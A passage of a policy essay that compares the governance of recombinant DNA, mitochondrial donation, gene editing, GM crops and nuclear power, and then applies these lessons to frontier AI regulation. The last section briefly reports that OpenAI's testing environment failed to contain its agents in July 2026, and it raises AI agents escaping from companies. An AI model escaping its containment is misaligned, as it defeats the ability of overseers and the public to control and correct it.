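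The board heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work, and banned the experiments that needed the most containment. Laboratories had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to check whether any were surviving in their workers' intestines. A new committee could inspect the laboratories, and the city could fine an offender $200 a day or close the laboratory.

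Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*). By December 1977 federal officials were considering looser guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber's *Recombinant DNA* (1977)). The biotechnology company Biogen later chose Cambridge for a plant partly because the city had settled its rules, but two weeks after Biogen announced its choice, the council recalled the board to write new rules for manufacturing (The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980)). The city nevertheless became a centre of the industry, and its current ordinance still requires laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines (City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022)).

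The epidemic that people feared never came, but that doesn't prove the ordinance worked. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than many had thought, and cities without such a law had no epidemic either. The board's clearer achievement was that it let the council approve the research without seeming to give in to Harvard, because residents who distrusted the university had watched people like themselves question its scientists for months.

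### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy, have a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter will pass the donor's small share on to her children.

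British law made this a crime unless Parliament approved regulations allowing it and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licensed the clinic. So the technique stayed off the market while the government consulted, much as superintelligence would under the 2025 Statement.

An expert panel reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time, it found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe. This is a weaker claim than saying they were safe, and the panel listed experiments that scientists should finish before treating anyone. The HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) described the decision as "quite properly for Parliament" because it depended on more than science.

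The HFEA consulted the public through workshops, a survey, open meetings, a group of patients and an online questionnaire (Humphris-Bach, 2015, *Public dialogue*). The results depended on who took part. In the survey of 979 people, 56% were positive about the treatment, a tenth were negative and a third were undecided or unsure (HuffPost UK's *Three-Parent Babies*). Opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in the online questionnaire, which anyone could answer.

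The HFEA announced "broad public support". Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline*, accused it of misrepresenting its own data. Of 1,235 people who answered the main question, 502 called the techniques unacceptable and 455 accepted them, 106 of these with caveats. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails were also opposed. Cussins and Shanks called this a majority against the techniques, but only about 46% of all responses (802 of 1,738) were opposed. The responses are also poor evidence of what the whole public thinks, since people with strong views are the most likely to write in. Cussins and Shanks's better complaint was that organisers had dropped a study from later discussion groups after it worried earlier participants, even though the organisers' own report described some people's trust in the techniques as "relatively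 fragile".

In an independent assessment, *Evaluation of the project*, Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) judged the workshops highly successful but found the survey's questions imprecise. Some participants in Cardiff doubted that their views would affect the decision, and the government's next consultation gave that doubt some support. It asked about the details of draft regulations, but four out of five of the 1,857 respondents argued for or against the whole idea, and ministers kept their policy, according to Hansard (2014).

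When MPs debated the regulations on 3 February 2015, the minister could cite five years of reviews and consultations (Parallel Parliament (2015)). MPs voted 382 to 128 in favour, and the House of Lords agreed three weeks later. By July 2025 the HFEA had individually approved 35 patients for treatment, and eight babies had been born (HFEA (2025)). Scientific American reported one further pregnancy among the 22 women treated.

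The government took four years to get from the first scientific review to the vote, and this caution probably harmed some families. About one British child in 6,500, or roughly 120 a year, is born with a serious mitochondrial disease. Many of these children's families would not have wanted the treatment or been eligible for it, but some women probably became too old to have a healthy child of their own while they waited.

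Clinics in other countries did not wait to offer mitochondrial replacement therapy, and BioNews lists births in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, August 2026) describes a *Nature* investigation into clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that sell the technique as an infertility treatment to women who have no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv charges at least $7,400. The evidence that the technique helps these women consists of a few small studies, including one of 25 patients with no control group.

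### Gene editing and the births in China

Scientists tried to restrain a related technology, human gene editing, without a law. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on the subject. The organisers' statement called it "irresponsible" to make changes that children would inherit until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, but calls on governments to enforce them.

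In November 2018, just before a second summit, the organisers learned that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. David Baltimore, who chaired the meeting, told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In the book by Jamieson and colleagues, Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge recall that the 2015 statement helped them respond by giving them an agreed standard for condemning the experiment. But the statement had not stopped He Jiankui, who needed only a small team and some willing couples. A Chinese court jailed him for three years in 2019, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

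Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts but were reluctant to attribute this to the summits' statements. Scientific disapproval probably deters researchers who want to publish and keep their jobs. It deters people less when they expect to become famous by going first. Being first at the frontier of AI is also worth far more money.

Informed members of the public may also be more open to a technology than scientific bodies are. In 2022 a British citizens' jury of people with experience of genetic conditions considered whether to allow embryo editing for serious diseases. All the jurors thought the government should consider debating a change in the law, though some wanted strong conditions first and a minority thought it was too early (Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023)). The jurors had more to gain from the technology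 than most people, so they are a poor guide to what a random sample would have decided.

### Genetically modified crops

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops. It commissioned a scientific review, an economic study and a national debate called *GM Nation?*, and was also waiting for the results of large field trials.

The scientific review, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, found that the GM foods already on sale posed a very low risk to health. It found no scientific case for banning or approving all GM crops, and recommended judging each one separately. The economists expected British farmers to gain little from the crops then available.

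The public was much more hostile, at least in the open debate. The debate included more than 600 local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. As with the mitochondrial questionnaire, people who felt strongly were the most likely to respond. When researchers evaluating the debate surveyed a representative sample, only a little over a third opposed GM food. Far fewer supported it, and many had no firm view.

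The organisers anticipated this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. The recruits met twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. They became more willing to believe that GM crops could help with medicine or poor countries' harvests, but also more worried about the risks. This counts against the assumption that people oppose a technology only because they don't understand it.

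The debate ended in July, just before the scientific review came out, and the field trials didn't report until October, so participants argued about the effects on wildlife without the best evidence. The trials found that two of the three spring-sown crops, beet and oilseed rape, were worse for weeds and insects than conventional varieties, because farmers could spray them with stronger weedkillers. Maize, the third, was better for them.

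In March 2004 the British government followed the scientists' advice to judge each crop separately. It rejected the GM beet and oilseed rape and approved the GM maize with conditions. Three weeks later the German company Bayer withdrew the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic, and nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since. Critics of GM crops got the outcome they wanted even though the government had approved the maize, because public hostility and strict rules had left Bayer with little to gain.

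European policy became a compromise between regulators and voters. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and in 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled against these delays after complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina. Since 2015 each member country has been able to ban growing GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half quickly did. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

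Rich Europeans lost little by refusing GM crops, since they had plenty of other food, but poorer people outside Europe may have lost more. No Zambians had been consulted in Europe, yet during a food shortage in 2002 their government refused American GM maize, partly because it feared for the country's exports to Europe.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government decided to keep Germany's nuclear reactors running for longer. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan. Within days Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months and set up two inquiries.

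In May, the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing body of engineers and scientists, reported that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's against flooding and power failure, though some older ones had little protection against an airliner crash. It did not call for closing all the reactors.

The other body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, had 17 members, including a cardinal, a sociologist, a trade-union leader and the chairman of the chemical company BASF. Some members thought no benefit could justify the risk of such a disaster. Others were willing to weigh nuclear power against the alternatives. The commission concluded that both views led to the same policy, since Germany could replace its reactors with less dangerous sources of energy. It recommended closing the reactors within a decade.

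The German government did not formally consult the public on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but public opposition was already clear. Large crowds had marched against nuclear power, and two weeks after the accident the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state for the first time. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of a gas shortage. By then opinion had turned, and 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said closing them was wrong.

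The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's reactor closures cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They compared what German power stations did after 2011 with a model of what they would have done if the closed reactors had kept running, and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In 2019 the climate researchers Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that Germany could still avoid about 16,000 deaths and 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035 if it closed coal plants before its remaining reactors.

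A rough calculation puts the expected loss from accidents well below that cost. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years. For ten reactors, that is a yearly risk of about 0.14%. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, well over twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing the ten reactors prevents an expected loss of about €0.7 billion a year. The lowest estimate of the cost of closing them is four times as high.

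Supporters of the closures can answer that a country may reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. But the ethics commission's argument depended on the factual premise that something safer would replace nuclear power, and for years the replacement was partly coal. A commission with more energy economists might have suggested closing the coal plants first.

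Italy shut its nuclear reactors after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new ones. In another referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, 94% of those who voted chose to repeal the law that allowed this, on a turnout of 55%. The 94% figure exaggerates opposition to nuclear power, because an Italian referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate takes part, which gave supporters a reason not to vote. The ballot also included a question about a law that helped Berlusconi avoid trial, which drew voters who disliked him.

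Italian voters could veto nuclear power by striking down a law, but they had no say in what replaced that law or in the rest of energy policy. Italy kept burning gas and buying electricity from France, which generates most of its power in nuclear reactors. In 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again.

### How the cases compare

| | Could people contain the risk locally? | Did a regulator have legal power? | Was delay cheap? | Could rivals proceed? |
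|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Mostly, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Yes, the city could fine or close laboratories | Fairly: about seven months | Yes, in the next town |
| Mitochondrial donation | Yes, to the families treated and their descendants | Yes, treatment without a licence was a crime | For the country, but not for some patients | Yes, in other countries |
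| Inherited gene editing | As above | Not effectively in China in 2018 | Yes, for most families | Yes, and one did |
| GM crops | Partly, since pollen and seeds spread | Yes | For Europeans, but perhaps not for others | Yes, mainly in the Americas |
| Nuclear power | Only partly, since fallout crosses borders | Yes | No, when coal replaced it | Yes, next door in France |

The difference between mitochondrial donation and inherited gene editing suggests that scientists' advice may be more effective when it is backed by law. Both techniques involved changes that descendants could inherit, and scientists advised caution about both. British clinics waited for Parliament to permit mitochondrial donation, while He Jiankui ignored a statement on gene editing that nobody could enforce. But He might have ignored a law too, and the British clinic had a strong reason to comply because it hoped to win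 a licence.

Rivals could go ahead in every case, but they seldom did much harm to those who had waited. When the Cambridge council voted in 1977, one councillor said that scientists barred from doing the work in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). A leak in Belmont might have reached Cambridge, but a baby born in Kyiv poses no danger to anyone in Newcastle, and British doctors can learn from what happens to the child.

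Four cases cannot show which way of consulting people works better in general. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few of them. The cases also come from different countries and decades, and historians wrote about them because something dramatic happened. A government that quietly took or ignored good advice is less likely to appear in such a list. No one knows what would have happened otherwise. If a dangerous organism had escaped from a Harvard laboratory in 1978, people would now cite the same board, with the same procedure, as a standard example of why amateurs should not judge science.

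### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Containing the risk locally looks harder for AI than it did for recombinant DNA. The Asilomar scientists could breed bacteria that died outside the laboratory, which protected people even if physical containment failed. Nobody has an equivalent for AI agents. OpenAI's locked testing environment failed to contain its agents in July 2026, and a thief could copy a model's weights to any large enough computer. A debate about AI would also have to cover both accidents and deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that the Cambridge debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored misuse.

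The HFEA can withhold licences, but no American regulator has that power over training or releasing frontier models. Congress could choose to create one that does. Case-by-case review would suit frontier AI fairly well, since only a few companies train such models, and they do so only a few times a year. However, the HFEA had experts who could understand the evidence and years to review it.

The harm a delay does depends on its length and on what people use in the meantime. Anthropic thought a six-week wait was acceptable. A pause of several years would delay medical treatments, as the British reviews did, but for many more patients. Germany's experience suggests that a government should consider what would replace whatever it restricts. A slowdown by American companies could increase some of the risks it was meant to reduce if their customers switched to less carefully tested Chinese models,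 but not if they kept using last year's American models.

As in the earlier cases, rivals can proceed while one country waits, but this matters more with AI. Britain could wait four years for mitochondrial donation without losing power relative to Mexico. An American government that waited that long on AI might lose its military advantage, and its citizens would still be exposed to any AI agents that escaped from a Chinese company. A unilateral slowdown would therefore protect Americans less than the Cambridge ordinance protected the people of Cambridge.

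Fewer groups can develop frontier AI than could work with recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA research needed only a laboratory bench, so no agreement could have covered everyone able to do it. Training a frontier model takes a vast data centre, and the United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest ones. Their two governments could therefore bring most potential developers under the same rules, if each could check on the other.
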